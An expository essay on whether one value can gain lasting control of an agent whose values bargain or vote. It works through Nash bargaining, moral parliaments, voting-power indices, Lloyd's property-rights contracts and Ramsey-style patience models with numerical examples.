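# Can one value take over an agent whose values bargain or vote?

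## Values as separate parties to a decision

Several theories in moral philosophy, decision theory and machine learning treat an agent's choices as the result of bargaining or voting among its separate values. The agent may be a program that learns from more than one objective at once, or a person who must act without knowing which moral theory is true. Many of these theories come from work on the second case, which is called moral uncertainty. They borrow freely from economics and politics, and may have some of the same problems. Among people, a party with a minority of the votes or the money sometimes gains control. Whether one value could do the same inside an agent depends on what the rules give each value at the start and what they let it do with that.

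Suppose a donor has 100 units of money to give away. One moral theory she finds plausible favours deworming pills for children abroad, and another favours soup kitchens in her home town. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) work through a similar case in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, with a credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.6 in the deworming theory and 0.4 in the soup-kitchen theory.

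Each theory here is treated as a value module, a part of an agent with its own ranking of outcomes and some influence over what the agent does. A module's share is the seats, votes or money the rules give it, and many proposals set this share equal to the credence in the theory. A module need not think or feel anything. Calling an outcome "better for" a module means only that it is higher in the module's ranking.

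A division of the money is Pareto-optimal when no alternative is better for one module without being worse for another. If the donor gives 50 units to deworming and 40 to the kitchens and throws 10 away, the division isn't Pareto-optimal, because she could give the 10 to deworming without taking anything from the kitchens. Every division that spends all 100 units is Pareto-optimal, including the two that give everything to one side, so the test rules out waste but doesn't settle how much each side should get.

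### Bargaining over the 100 units

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way of picking one point from such a set. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a weighted form of it to moral theories. Write u for the value of an agreement by a module's own ranking, d for the value, by the same ranking, of what follows if the modules reach no agreement, and p for the module's weight, which here is its credence. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

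(u₁ − d₁)^(p₁) × (u₂ − d₂)^(p₂)

Each bracketed term is one module's gain from agreeing. The disagreement point is the outcome if the modules reach no agreement, and an agreement is a candidate only if it leaves no module worse off than that outcome would.

Suppose each module's utility is the number of units that go to its cause, and that without an agreement nobody gets anything. If x units go to deworming, the quantity to maximise is x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives 0.6/x = 0.4/(100 − x), so x = 60, which leaves 40 units for the kitchens. The product is about 51.0 at this 60–40 split, 50 at an even split, 49.9 at 70–30, and zero if either side takes everything.

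The match between credence and money depends on the disagreement point. When people bargain, that point is what would happen if the talks failed. No talks take place inside one agent, so the theorist has to choose the point, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note. They consider the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery that gives the whole decision to one theory with a probability equal to its credence, and a fixed fallback such as doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a market analogy, in which each theory owns its share of the money and spends it as it likes if no deal improves on that. All of these lead to 60 and 40 in the donor's case, so the example doesn't show how much the choice can matter.

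Changing the fallback can change a module's influence, meaning how much its ranking changes what the agent does, without changing its share of the credence. If there is no agreement, suppose a standing order sends 30 units to the soup kitchens and the other 70 go unspent. The kitchen module then starts from 30, and only 70 units are left to bargain over. Deworming gets 0.6 of those, which is 42, and the kitchens end up with 58, the larger part of the money, even though their module has the smaller credence.

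An agreement can also be better for both sides than splitting the money. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, an agent has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more people and a theory that condemns it. If each theory's module spent half her money on its favourite cause, one on a fertility charity and the other on a contraception charity, the effects would cancel and the result would score 0 on both theories. Malaria nets are second best on both, and giving all the money to nets scores 3 on each, which makes it the Nash solution.

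Nash derived the unweighted formula from four conditions: rescaling one party's utilities does not change the result, the result is Pareto-optimal, parties in identical positions do equally well, and removing an option that would not have won makes no difference. With unequal weights, the condition about identical positions no longer holds. The rescaling condition still holds, and it accounts for most of the difference between bargaining and adding values up.

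### Adding values up under fixed weights

The most popular rule in the literature on moral uncertainty, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), involves no negotiation. The agent scores each option by each theory, multiplies each score by its credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply MEC to the donor, assuming that each theory counts a unit spent on its favoured cause as five times as choiceworthy as a unit spent on the other. If x of the 100 units go to deworming, the gift scores 100 + 4x on the deworming theory and 500 − 4x on the soup-kitchen theory. Weighted by the donor's credences of 0.6 and 0.4, these scores add up to 260 + 0.8x. The 60–40 split scores 308 and giving everything to deworming scores 340, so the soup kitchens get nothing.

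A theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) supports this kind of adding up. It concerns how an overall judgement about a society should depend on what is good for its members. Harsanyi assumed that each member's ranking and the overall ranking obey expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. He also assumed that the overall ranking follows the members whenever they agree about a gamble. These assumptions imply that the overall ranking goes by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

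Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof whose central step is only a few lines long and also applies to modules. Suppose there are two coin flips. In the first, heads satisfies both modules and tails satisfies neither. In the second, heads satisfies only the deworming module and tails satisfies only the kitchen module. Both flips give each module a one-in-two chance of being satisfied, so each module is indifferent between them, and the agent as a whole must be too. If satisfying neither module has a value of zero, expected utility then makes the value of satisfying both equal to the sum of the values of satisfying each alone.

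Harsanyi proved his theorem about people, but his argument doesn't require the parties to be people. Philosophers have attacked both of its premises. Some reject the axioms of expected utility theory, particularly Independence, the rule that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles cannot change which is better. Others accept that the whole's preferences should follow those of its parts when outcomes are certain, but deny this for gambles. The theorem also does not determine the weights. MEC uses credences as weights, which makes sense only if the scores of different moral theories share a common scale, and philosophers dispute whether one exists.

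Bargaining breaks Independence. Suppose the donor has equal credence in her two theories and the disagreement point is zero for both. Giving all the money to deworming or all of it to the kitchens makes the Nash product zero. A fair coin flip between those gifts gives each module an expected 50 units and a product of 50, so bargaining ranks the gamble above both of its possible outcomes, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, concludes more generally that the Nash solution cannot be read as the choice of a single agent who obeys the standard axioms. Any Nash solution on a convex set of options does maximise some weighted sum, but those weights depend on the options and the disagreement point, whereas under Harsanyi's theorem they are fixed. A module with a fixed weight cannot save influence for later or use it up, because its weight tomorrow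 is the same whatever the agent does today.

Fixed weights, however, can also let one value take over, even without strategic behavior. If every score in the soup-kitchen theory is multiplied by ten, as if the whole matter were ten times as important under that theory, the donor's total becomes 2,060 − 13.6x. Every unit now goes to the kitchens, although her credences have not changed. Even with a credence of only 0.01, the soup-kitchen theory would determine the whole allocation once its stakes were more than 99 times those of its rival. Philosophers call this fanaticism: a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false determines what she does because so much is at stake if it is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with a woman who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer, but gives nearly all her time and money to them because about 10^19 are alive at any time, more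 than a billion for every human.

Not everyone counts fanaticism as a fault. A rule that avoids it must either refuse tiny extra risks for enormous gains or rank options in circles. Still, fanaticism is the clearest case of one value taking over an agent, and much of bargaining's appeal is that it blocks this. If the kitchen module's utilities grow tenfold, the Nash product grows by the same factor at every division of the money, so the best division is still 60–40.

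### Three kinds of module

The moral parliament is the best known of the designs that let values negotiate. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and worked on it with Toby Ord. The first public sketch was a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009). In it, each moral theory sends delegates to an imagined parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote. If an agent has 10% credence in utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, the parliament would mostly serve her own interests but might give part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else to get it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) adds detail to the procedure. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates negotiate in the belief that each option's chance of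 winning equals its share of the votes (proportional chances voting), which gives even small blocs something to bargain with.

Newberry and Ord apply this to a woman ordering dinner, with 100 delegates representing her values. Forty delegates count only human welfare and favour the pork pie. Thirty count the welfare of all vertebrates and favour linguine with clams. Ten count all animals and favour lentil curry, and the remaining twenty forbid only pork. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because no bloc objects to it strongly. They base this on judgement rather than a model of bargaining, but it shows how an option favoured by only ten delegates could win.

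A module in this design is a bloc of delegates that can plan, make offers and keep promises within a session. It is much less clear what the bloc can do between sessions. Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as appearing in mid-session whenever a hard decision comes up, which suggests that the delegates have no past. Memory would also make the trick with the votes hard to sustain, because a delegate who could look back over fifty sessions would notice that the largest bloc of votes had won all of them. The question matters in practice because *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses using the parliament to steer AI agents, with, for example, 40% of the delegates for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantian and virtue ethics.

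Subagent models start from behaviour that shows gaps in an agent's preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* quotes an example from an earlier essay by John Wentworth, in which an agent with anchovy pizza will not swap it for mushroom, and the same agent with mushroom will not swap it for anchovy. No single utility function over toppings describes this, but two subagents can if one ranks anchovy higher, the other ranks mushroom higher, and every trade needs the consent of both. Each subagent is just a ranking with a veto. It compares the offer with what the agent already has, and the basic model gives it no memory, foresight or way to make promises. The agent's history still matters, because the vetoes protect whichever topping it currently has. Wentworth first thought such an agent need not be wasting anything, but later changed his mind.

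Gaps of this kind also weaken Harsanyi's result. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon show in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that when the parties and the whole may leave some options unranked, a set of weighted sums replaces the single weighted sum. Fixed weights and subagents are therefore more similar than they seem. An agent with one set of weights can rank everything, but with several sets it may have no ranking between the two pizzas.

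In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and a program with several objectives learns from several reward signals at once. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives each moral theory its own voter and trains the voters on versions of the trolley problem, where saving several people means harming one. Under one of its methods, Nash voting, each voter has a limited budget of votes to use over one full run of the task. A module here is an objective plus a learned habit of voting. It plans in the sense that training reinforces votes that serve its objective later in the run. It remembers whatever its inputs record, and it can make promises only if the designer builds a way to send and enforce them.

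### The parliament as a bargaining problem

Bostrom's sketch doesn't specify how delegates bargain, so it yields few definite predictions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made it precise by leaving out the voting. In their model, the players are moral theories, the weights are the credences in them, and the outcome is the weighted Nash solution. The model has some of the virtues people hoped for in the parliament. It needs no common scale between theories. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence changes nothing, so a module cannot gain by multiplying. The model also favours compromise. Suppose one option scores 1 for one theory and 0 for the other, a second does the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 for both. The model selects the third option for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

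Bargaining resists fanaticism but is not immune to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the condition under which a theory with very low credence gets its way completely, and it depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that a theory with credence 0.01 faces one with 0.99 over two options, and that failing to agree would be no worse for the small theory than losing. The small theory then wins outright if failing to agree would set the large theory back by more than 99 times what it loses by giving in. The threshold is also 99 under MEC, but here it applies to how bad a breakdown would be for the large theory. A module can therefore no longer get its way by having enormous stakes, but it could if something made the disagreement point terrible for everyone else.

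Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have two objections of their own, one of which concerns gambling. Many donors who are unsure which cause to support are inclined to split their money. The Nash model seems to support them, but it rates giving the whole sum to one cause chosen by a weighted coin flip just as highly, and few of those donors would agree.

They call their other complaint the problem of small worlds. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory that cares far more about the donation and a common-sense theory that cares far more about the killing. If she takes the choices one at a time, the Nash solution is to flip a fair coin for each. If she takes them together, it is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction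 risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 for both theories. The two coin flips average 0 for each theory on the same scale. The verdict therefore depends on how she groups her decisions, and no grouping short of her whole life seems less arbitrary than another. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right grouping is whatever plan the agent can decide on now, which in Jenny's case covers both choices.

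The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. The abstract of a later working paper under the same title, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), also favours MEC. The 2024 journal version is milder and, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, finds bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC. That dispute is about which rule gives the best advice to someone in moral doubt. The model is less informative about what happens when the same modules bargain repeatedly, because each bargaining problem takes its credences and disagreement point as given.

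Jenny's case shows why repetition matters. The good outcome requires each theory to give way on the choice it cares less about, which is possible only if both choices are negotiated together. Newberry and Ord see the same difficulty in the parliament. Separate sessions can produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series, while a single session covering a whole life is too complicated to be useful. An obvious middle way is to let modules persist from one decision to the next, with some record of who gave way and who is owed. This would recover many of the lost bargains, but it would also give a module what it needs to build a small share into a large one. The question for each design is therefore whether it lets a module carry influence from one decision to the next.

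## What counts as lasting control by one module

Suppose three value modules, A, B and C, hold 45, 35 and 20 of the 100 seats in an agent's internal parliament. They vote yes or no on each proposal, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. No module can pass a proposal alone, but any two can pass one together, so under this rule all three have equal influence, even though A has more than twice as many seats as C.

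### Seats and influence under majority rule

Political scientists measure this kind of influence with the Banzhaf index. The lawyer John Banzhaf popularized it in 1965, when he argued against the weighted voting on a county board in New York State. By his account, three of the board's six members together held 5 of the 30 votes but could never change a result.

The index is based on winning combinations, which are sets of modules whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. A module is critical to a winning combination if the proposal would fail without its votes. A module's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the total of these counts for all modules. The table covers the original seats and a parliament in which six of C's seats have gone to A. B and C always fail alone.

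| Modules voting yes | Votes at 45/35/20 | Critical | Votes at 51/35/14 | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (fails) | none | 51 | A |
| A and B | 80 | A, B | 86 | A |
| A and C | 65 | A, C | 65 | A |
| B and C | 55 | B, C | 49 (fails) | none |
| A, B and C | 100 | none | 100 | A |

At 45/35/20, each module is critical two times out of six, so each has an index of one third. At 51/35/14, A is critical four times and the others never are, so A's index is 1 and B and C have no influence, with an index of 0, even though B still has 35 seats.

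The index changes suddenly. Moving four seats from C to A leaves it the same, because B and C still have 51 votes together. A fifth seat brings A to 50, so nothing can pass without A, though A still needs a partner. The index is then three fifths for A and one fifth each for B and C. A sixth seat gives A a majority by itself and an index of one. If C's seats went to B instead, C could give up 14 of its 20 and still have an index of one third.

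Authors scale the count in different ways. The version above is the one people usually report, according to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), but *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides the count by the number of all possible combinations, which is eight here. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, adds modules to a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often each one turns a losing coalition into a winning one. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains that power on this measure, too, comes from the chance of being pivotal and not from the amount a player holds. The two indices agree when A has 45 seats and when it has 51, but at 50 seats the Shapley–Shubik index gives A two thirds instead of three fifths. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with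 a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) concludes that no single index suits every purpose.

Both indices measure a priori power, which depends only on the voting rules, not on what the voters prefer. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A priori voting power*, discuss the objection that such a measure is worthless because it differs from actual power. The objection has some force for value modules, whose rankings a designer may know in full. If B and C rank nearly everything alike, they will outvote A by 55 to 45 almost every time, and A's index of one third means little. An index of 1 is still informative, because a module with 51 seats decides every vote whatever its rivals prefer.

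The order of the votes can also matter, and neither index takes account of it. Suppose A ranks three options in the order x, y, z, B ranks them y, z, x, and C ranks them z, x, y. Different majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the parliament votes on x against y and then puts the winner against z, and every module follows its ranking, the result is z, the first choice of C, which has only 20 seats. Newberry and Ord describe a cycle like this in majority preferences among three equal blocs and call it a major theoretical defect of the parliament.

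### How a dislike of risk costs a module influence

Bargaining removes the sudden jump at 51 seats, but it doesn't keep a module's influence proportional to its share. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives an example in which a module loses influence even though no other module is trying to weaken it. An investment banker plans to donate most of her earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations.

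Let x be the fraction of the money that goes to health. The climate theory is risk-neutral, with utility 1 − x. The health theory is risk-averse, with utility √x, so half the money for certain has a utility of about 0.71, while a coin flip for all of it has an expected utility of 0.5.

Now suppose the disagreement point is a lottery that gives the whole decision to the health theory with probability 0.6 and to the climate theory with probability 0.4. The lottery scores 0.6 for health and 0.4 for climate. Since √0.36 is also 0.6, the health module does at least as well with any certain amount of 36 or more of the 100 units. The climate module needs at least 40 units, so every certain division that both could accept gives health between 36 and 60 units. The upper limit matches health's credence.

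The Nash solution maximises

(√x − 0.6)^0.6 × (0.6 − x)^0.4

Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives 0.7x − 0.24√x − 0.18 = 0, so √x is about 0.707 and x is about 0.499. The modules with 60% and 40% of the credence therefore each direct about 50 units. Lloyd gives the same result for a disagreement point where each theory gets its worst outcome, but the formula then yields only about 43 units for health.

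Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's influence should depend on its attitude to risk. In his proposal each theory owns its share of the money outright, so the health module can spend 60 units without entering a lottery. A defender of the Nash solution could answer that the health module loses nothing by its own ranking, because 50 units for certain score 0.71 and the lottery scores 0.6. That is correct, but the risk comes from the theorist's choice of a lottery as the disagreement point, not from the banker's situation.

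### Voting by lottery

Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting, partly to address majority domination. Under this rule, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the seats are split 51/35/14, A's favourite would win 51% of the time instead of always, and the 51st seat would add one percentage point to its chance, like every other seat.

The lottery also gives a majority module a reason to compromise. Suppose each module scores its own favourite at 1 and the other two favourites at 0, and a fourth option scores 0.8 for all three. Under majority rule, A's own votes are enough to win its favourite, so it has nothing to gain from the fourth option. Under the lottery, voting for favourites gives A an expected 0.51, B 0.35 and C 0.14, so all three do better with the compromise. Delegates can also trade votes between motions and propose new options before the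 vote, which makes them more likely to find a compromise.

If the agent actually held the lottery, it would sometimes choose an option that almost every delegate rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this because their lottery is only imagined, and the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom introduced this trick in his first sketch to remove the 50% threshold without the drawbacks of randomising. In the example above, the compromise gets all 100 votes, so it wins whether or not the lottery is held.

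Where there is no good compromise, however, the imagined lottery can leave small modules worse off than open majority rule. Suppose that in the 45/35/20 example, B and C each score the other's favourite at 0.3 and A's at 0. If they know that the most votes win, they can put their 55 votes behind one of their two favourites and defeat A. If they believe a lottery will decide, C expects 0.20 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.305 from voting for its own favourite and only 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 from joining B. B has even less reason to join C, and no other division of their 55 votes is better for both. They vote separately, A's favourite wins with 45 votes, and B and C get nothing. Delegates who remember nothing between sessions will do the same next time. Even if a theorist may stipulate that delegates never learn how the parliament really decides, doing so helps the largest module in cases like this one.

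### A definition and four cases

A module has lasting control when it settles later decisions against its rivals' wishes and the rivals cannot undo this under the rules. This is a working definition, as work on moral parliaments has no standard definition of a takeover. The rules include those for trading, voting and changing the shares when the agent gets new evidence. A module's influence can differ from its share without amounting to a takeover. A module also lacks control if its favourite option always wins only because the others favour it too.

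Suppose the agent finds a good argument for the theory behind A. Its credence in that theory rises from 0.45 to 0.6, and A's seats rise with it. Under majority rule A now wins every vote, but it doesn't have lasting control, because a good argument on the other side would take the seats away by the same rule that gave them. A would have lasting control if it used its majority to stop the agent from looking at further evidence, or to fix the seats at their present numbers.

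Winning one decision, however important, doesn't count either if the rivals keep their influence over the next one. In Lloyd's treatment of indivisible choices, for example, each theory receives a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that theory, and the theories can trade tickets before the draw. One theory may end up owning the whole lottery, and with it the decision, but the next choice starts with new tickets. Similarly, if A wins a vote to give away the agent's entire fortune, B and C suffer a heavy loss, but A still has no control over what the agent does afterwards. A single vote could give A lasting control if it permanently reallocated the seats.

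A module that starts with 51 fixed seats under majority rule has lasting control from the first day, but it hasn't taken over, because the rules gave it that control. A small module can also start with control. Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, an agent follows whichever theory she thinks most probable. Newberry and Ord compare this to a parliament that gives absolute power to the party with the most delegates. They describe an agent with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is the most probable single theory, so she must follow it even where all ten utilitarian variants agree that she shouldn't. This kind of control is a fault in the design, and a designer can find it before the first vote by working out which modules' votes could ever change the outcome.

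The remaining case is a majority that a module gains through deals. Suppose C permanently transfers six seats to A in return for A's support on the matter C ranks highest. A now has 51 seats, and the other 49 votes cannot reverse the transfer, so A has built lasting control from a limited share. If C had only lent the seats for one session, A's control would end with the session. After the permanent transfer, C's remaining 14 seats can't change any outcome under majority rule, so C has in effect given up the influence of all 20. B has lost just as much influence, though it wasn't a party to the deal.

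### Shifts that every module accepted

That deal is easy to criticise because of B's position, but it is harder to say what is wrong with a shift that every module accepted beforehand. Suppose A, B and C agree to draw lots once, with chances of 45%, 35% and 20%, and to let the winner direct all of the agent's resources from then on. If each module's utility is proportional to the resources it directs, each values the draw and a permanent 45/35/20 division equally. The Nash model also scores the two equally, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count against the model in the case of a single donation. If following a single plan also reduces waste, all three modules prefer the draw. After the draw, the winner has lasting control under the definition, because the losers now want to reverse the result and cannot.

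The argument for allowing such a shift is that every module preferred the agreement to none, so a rule against the agreement would have made each module worse off by its own ranking. Harsanyi's theorem relies on a similar premise, that the whole should follow its parts when they agree about a gamble. Lloyd gives the same reason for modelling theories as traders in a market, where every trade benefits both sides if the traders are fully informed and rational.

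Even so, Lloyd does not let every agreed deal stand. In one of his examples, an agent has equal credence in two theories and 100 units to spend now, with a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. The second theory favours a use of the later money that the first theory ranks as extremely bad. The two modules therefore make a contract from which both gain in expectation. The first module spends its 50 units now on the second theory's preferred option. In return, if the later money arrives, the second module will spend about 25 of its 50 units as the first theory prefers.

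Suppose the money does arrive. If the agent keeps to the contract, about 75 of the 100 new units go where the first theory prefers. Lloyd would instead use the bargain the modules would have made if they had known all along that the money was coming, which sends only about 55 units there. He argues that the agent should not be "governed by the dead hand of her past evidence". He treats changes in credence the same way. If the agent has moved most of her credence from one theory to another since the contract, the theory she moved away from loses much of what the contract gave it.

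Lloyd's rule is a problem because the contract was a form of insurance. The first module gave up its 50 units whether or not the later money came, and the rule cuts the payout in the only case where there is one. A module that foresaw this wouldn't have agreed to those terms. Lloyd deals with this by stipulating that the theories believe contracts about the future will be strictly enforced, a belief that is false whenever the evidence or the credences change. His design therefore depends on a mistaken belief, much as the imagined lottery does.

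The dispute depends on what the modules' agreement is for. A person who relied on a broken promise has a legitimate complaint, but it is doubtful that a module can have one. If it can't, its earlier agreement shows only that the plan looked good on the evidence the agent had then. The agreement also leaves out any theory that the agent comes to find plausible later. Such a theory was not included in the lottery and would have no influence afterwards, however high the agent's credence in it became. The most serious drawback of an agreed and irreversible shift is therefore that the agent can no longer act on what she learns about her values. If a designer has fixed the modules and their shares permanently, whatever the evidence, this drawback disappears and the case for letting the shift stand is much stronger.

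## Borrowing and saving influence over time

A module saves influence when it uses less than its share in one decision and keeps the rest for a later one. It borrows influence when it uses more than its share now and gives up part of its share later. A module can save on its own if the rules let it keep what it doesn't use, but borrowing usually requires a lender that gives up influence now for a claim on influence later. In principle, either the borrower or the lender could build up control through such a loan.

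### Contracts about the future

Lloyd's property rights theory describes such deals in detail. Each moral theory can use the resources that the agent's credence entitles it to, trade them with other theories, or make contracts about how it will use them. The theories keep making deals until no further deal would benefit all of its parties. The agent should then carry out the theories' combined actions.

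The resources include time as well as money. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who must choose a career and decide where to donate. She has some credence in a theory that favours global health and some in one that favours fighting climate change. Each theory owns part of her working hours and part of her wealth. If the climate theory mainly values research by people like Kathleen, and the health theory mainly values money, the climate theory buys extra hours and pays with its wealth and its research wages. Kathleen then does more climate research than her credence alone would suggest, and all her donations go to health charities. If Kathleen's wealth doesn't cover her future living costs, Lloyd divides the shortfall between the theories by credence. A theory can therefore begin in debt, which it must earn or trade its way out of before it can donate anything.

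In another of Lloyd's examples, the deal moves influence between periods. An agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and will receive another 100 later. Each unit scores as follows under the two theories.

| Option | When available | Points per unit, theory 1 | Points per unit, theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | now | 10 | 1 |
| E | now and later | 2 | 2 |
| F | later | 1 | 10 |

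If each theory always spends its own 50 units on its favourite option, each ends with 750 points. Theory 2 can instead lend its 50 units to theory 1 now, so that all 100 go to D. Theory 1 then gives theory 2 its own 50 units later, so that all 100 go to F. Each theory ends with 1,100 points.

This loan carries no interest, but theory 1 would agree to repay much more than it borrowed. It gains 8 points from each borrowed unit and loses only 1 for each unit it later hands over, so it could repay up to 400 units for the 50 it borrowed and be no worse off than without a deal. If more periods followed with the same options as the second and 100 fresh units in each, theory 1 could give up its whole share in up to eight of them. Lloyd sets no limit on how far ahead a contract may reach, so a theory could give up all its influence for a long time through a loan it had good reason to accept.

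The terms of a deal depend on the bargaining rule. Lloyd avoids the Nash solution because it requires every theory to rank gambles by expected utility, and some moral theories don't. He considers only deals that are Pareto-optimal and leave no theory worse off than it would be with no deal. For each of these deals, he calculates the fraction of them that each theory ranks no higher than that deal. He then picks the deal whose lowest fraction across the theories is highest. Suppose one theory ranks three deals X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Z, Y, X, and a third ranks them Y, X, Z. The rule selects Y, the only deal that no theory ranks last.

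Kaczmarek, Lloyd and colleagues keep the idea of ownership but return to the unweighted Nash solution. Credence already determines what each theory owns, so it isn't used again as an exponent. The unweighted product favours equal gains, so a deal from which two theories gain 4 each scores 16, while one from which they gain 2 and 6 scores only 12. A theory with little credence has less to trade, but it bargains over the gains from a trade on the same terms as a partner with more credence.

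For sequences of choices, they suggest giving each theory priority in the choices with the highest stakes by its own standards. Under decisionism, their rule for grouping choices, contracts can arrange this only between choices covered by a plan the agent can decide on now. Almost no human can decide on a plan for the rest of her life unless she knows she is about to die. Decisionism would therefore keep the modules' debts fairly short in a human. An agent that could commit to plans for decades ahead would let its modules borrow against far more of their future.

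Lloyd's contracts could also be exploited in a working mechanism. Suppose the agent in his example ignores the first half of the deal and spends all of the first 100 units on E. Lloyd holds that she should still spend all of the later 100 on F, because the contract had settled what she ought to do, whatever she actually did. Theory 2 then scores 1,200 and theory 1 only 300. This is coherent as a standard for judging actions, but in a real system, a module that could make the agent break the first half of a deal would gain the influence promised in the second half without having given any up in the first.

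In this example the agent has to spend the first 100 units at once, so a theory can save only by lending. If the agent could leave money in the bank, someone would have to decide who owns the balance. If it returns to a common pool that the agent divides again by credence, a theory with half the credence that sets aside 10 units gets only 5 of them back. It can't build control by saving, but it also has little reason to save. If the balance instead stays with the theory that saved it, differences in patience matter.

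### How patience concentrates influence

Suppose two modules each own 100 units, receive nothing more, and keep whatever they don't spend. Each gets utility ln c from spending c units in a period, so every doubling of its spending is worth the same to it. The patient module multiplies the value of spending by 0.99 for each period of delay, and the impatient one by 0.95. Call this discount factor β, the return on savings R, and the starting wealth W. Each module chooses its spending c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on to maximise

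ln c₀ + β ln c₁ + β² ln c₂ + …

while the present value of its spending, c₀ + c₁/R + c₂/R² + …, equals W.

Under the best plan, the module can't gain by moving a little spending from one period to the next. One more unit spent in period t adds about 1/cₜ to utility. If the module saves that unit, the unit becomes R units in the next period and adds βR/cₜ₊₁. Setting the two equal gives cₜ₊₁ = βRcₜ, so spending in period t is c₀(βR)^t, with a present value of c₀β^t. These present values add up to c₀/(1 − β), which must equal W, so c₀ = (1 − β)W. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so the patient module always spends 1% of what it has, and the impatient one 5%.

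The ratio of the patient module's spending to the impatient module's in period t is

(0.01/0.05) × (0.99/0.95)^t

The return R cancels out, so the interest rate doesn't affect the result as long as both modules earn the same rate. The ratio starts at 0.2 and reaches 1 when t = ln 5 / ln(0.99/0.95), which is about 39. The table shows the case without interest.

| Period | Patient module spends | Impatient module spends | Patient module's part of spending | Patient module's part of wealth |
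|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 17% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 1.79 | 31% | 70% |
| 39 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 93% | 98% |

Neither module borrows, and without interest each spends 100 units in total over all periods. The impatient module spends early, as it prefers, and would make the same choices again. But by period 100 it has very little influence on what the agent does, and it would welcome an even split of the remaining wealth. Whether the patient module has lasting control depends on how the agent makes decisions. If each module spends its own money, the impatient one still directs its small remainder. If the majority of the wealth decides, the patient module controls the agent from period 1 onwards, and no rule lets the impatient module win the majority back.

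### What the impatient keep

Economists call the general version of this result Ramsey's conjecture, after Frank Ramsey, who described the underlying model in 1928. Hayashi explains that at a constant interest rate, the wealth of less patient households shrinks towards zero or subsistence, while that of more patient households grows without limit. In the example above, the dividing line is βR = 1. At a return of 3% a period, the patient module's wealth grows by about 2% each period and the impatient module's shrinks by about 2%.

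Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, modeled households that differ in patience and face an interest rate that depends on how much capital they have saved. The households earn equal wages and can't borrow against future ones. In the long-run steady state, the return on capital is just high enough to keep the most patient household from running down its savings. Every other household is too impatient to hold savings at that return, so the most patient one owns all the capital. The others still earn and spend their full wage in every period.

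The ban on borrowing protects the less patient households. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, let each household borrow against its next N periods of wages. In the steady state, every household except the most patient one borrows as much as it can. The most patient household owns all the capital and is owed all the debt. Each borrower can spend only its wage multiplied by δ^N, where δ is the most patient household's discount factor. Total consumption is the same for every N, so looser credit only moves consumption from the borrowers to the lender, whose share approaches 100% as N grows.

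The same arithmetic applies to two modules that each receive 50 new units per period, if the patient one lends at its own discount rate of about 1% a period. If the impatient module can pledge 10 periods of its share, it ends up with about 45 units to spend each period. If it can pledge 100 periods, it ends up with about 18, because it owes some 3,140 units and interest takes 32 of its 50. If it can pledge 500 periods, it ends up with about a third of a unit.

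An economy need not settle into this steady state. Becker and colleagues construct one in which households can borrow against two periods of wages and the stock of capital alternates forever between two levels, but the impatient households still always borrow up to their limit. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin find that less patient agents may hold some capital permanently if new agents without any capital keep entering the economy.

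### Are value modules like these households?

Economists proved these results for households with perfect foresight in competitive markets. Applying them to value modules is conjectural, and more plausible for some designs than others.

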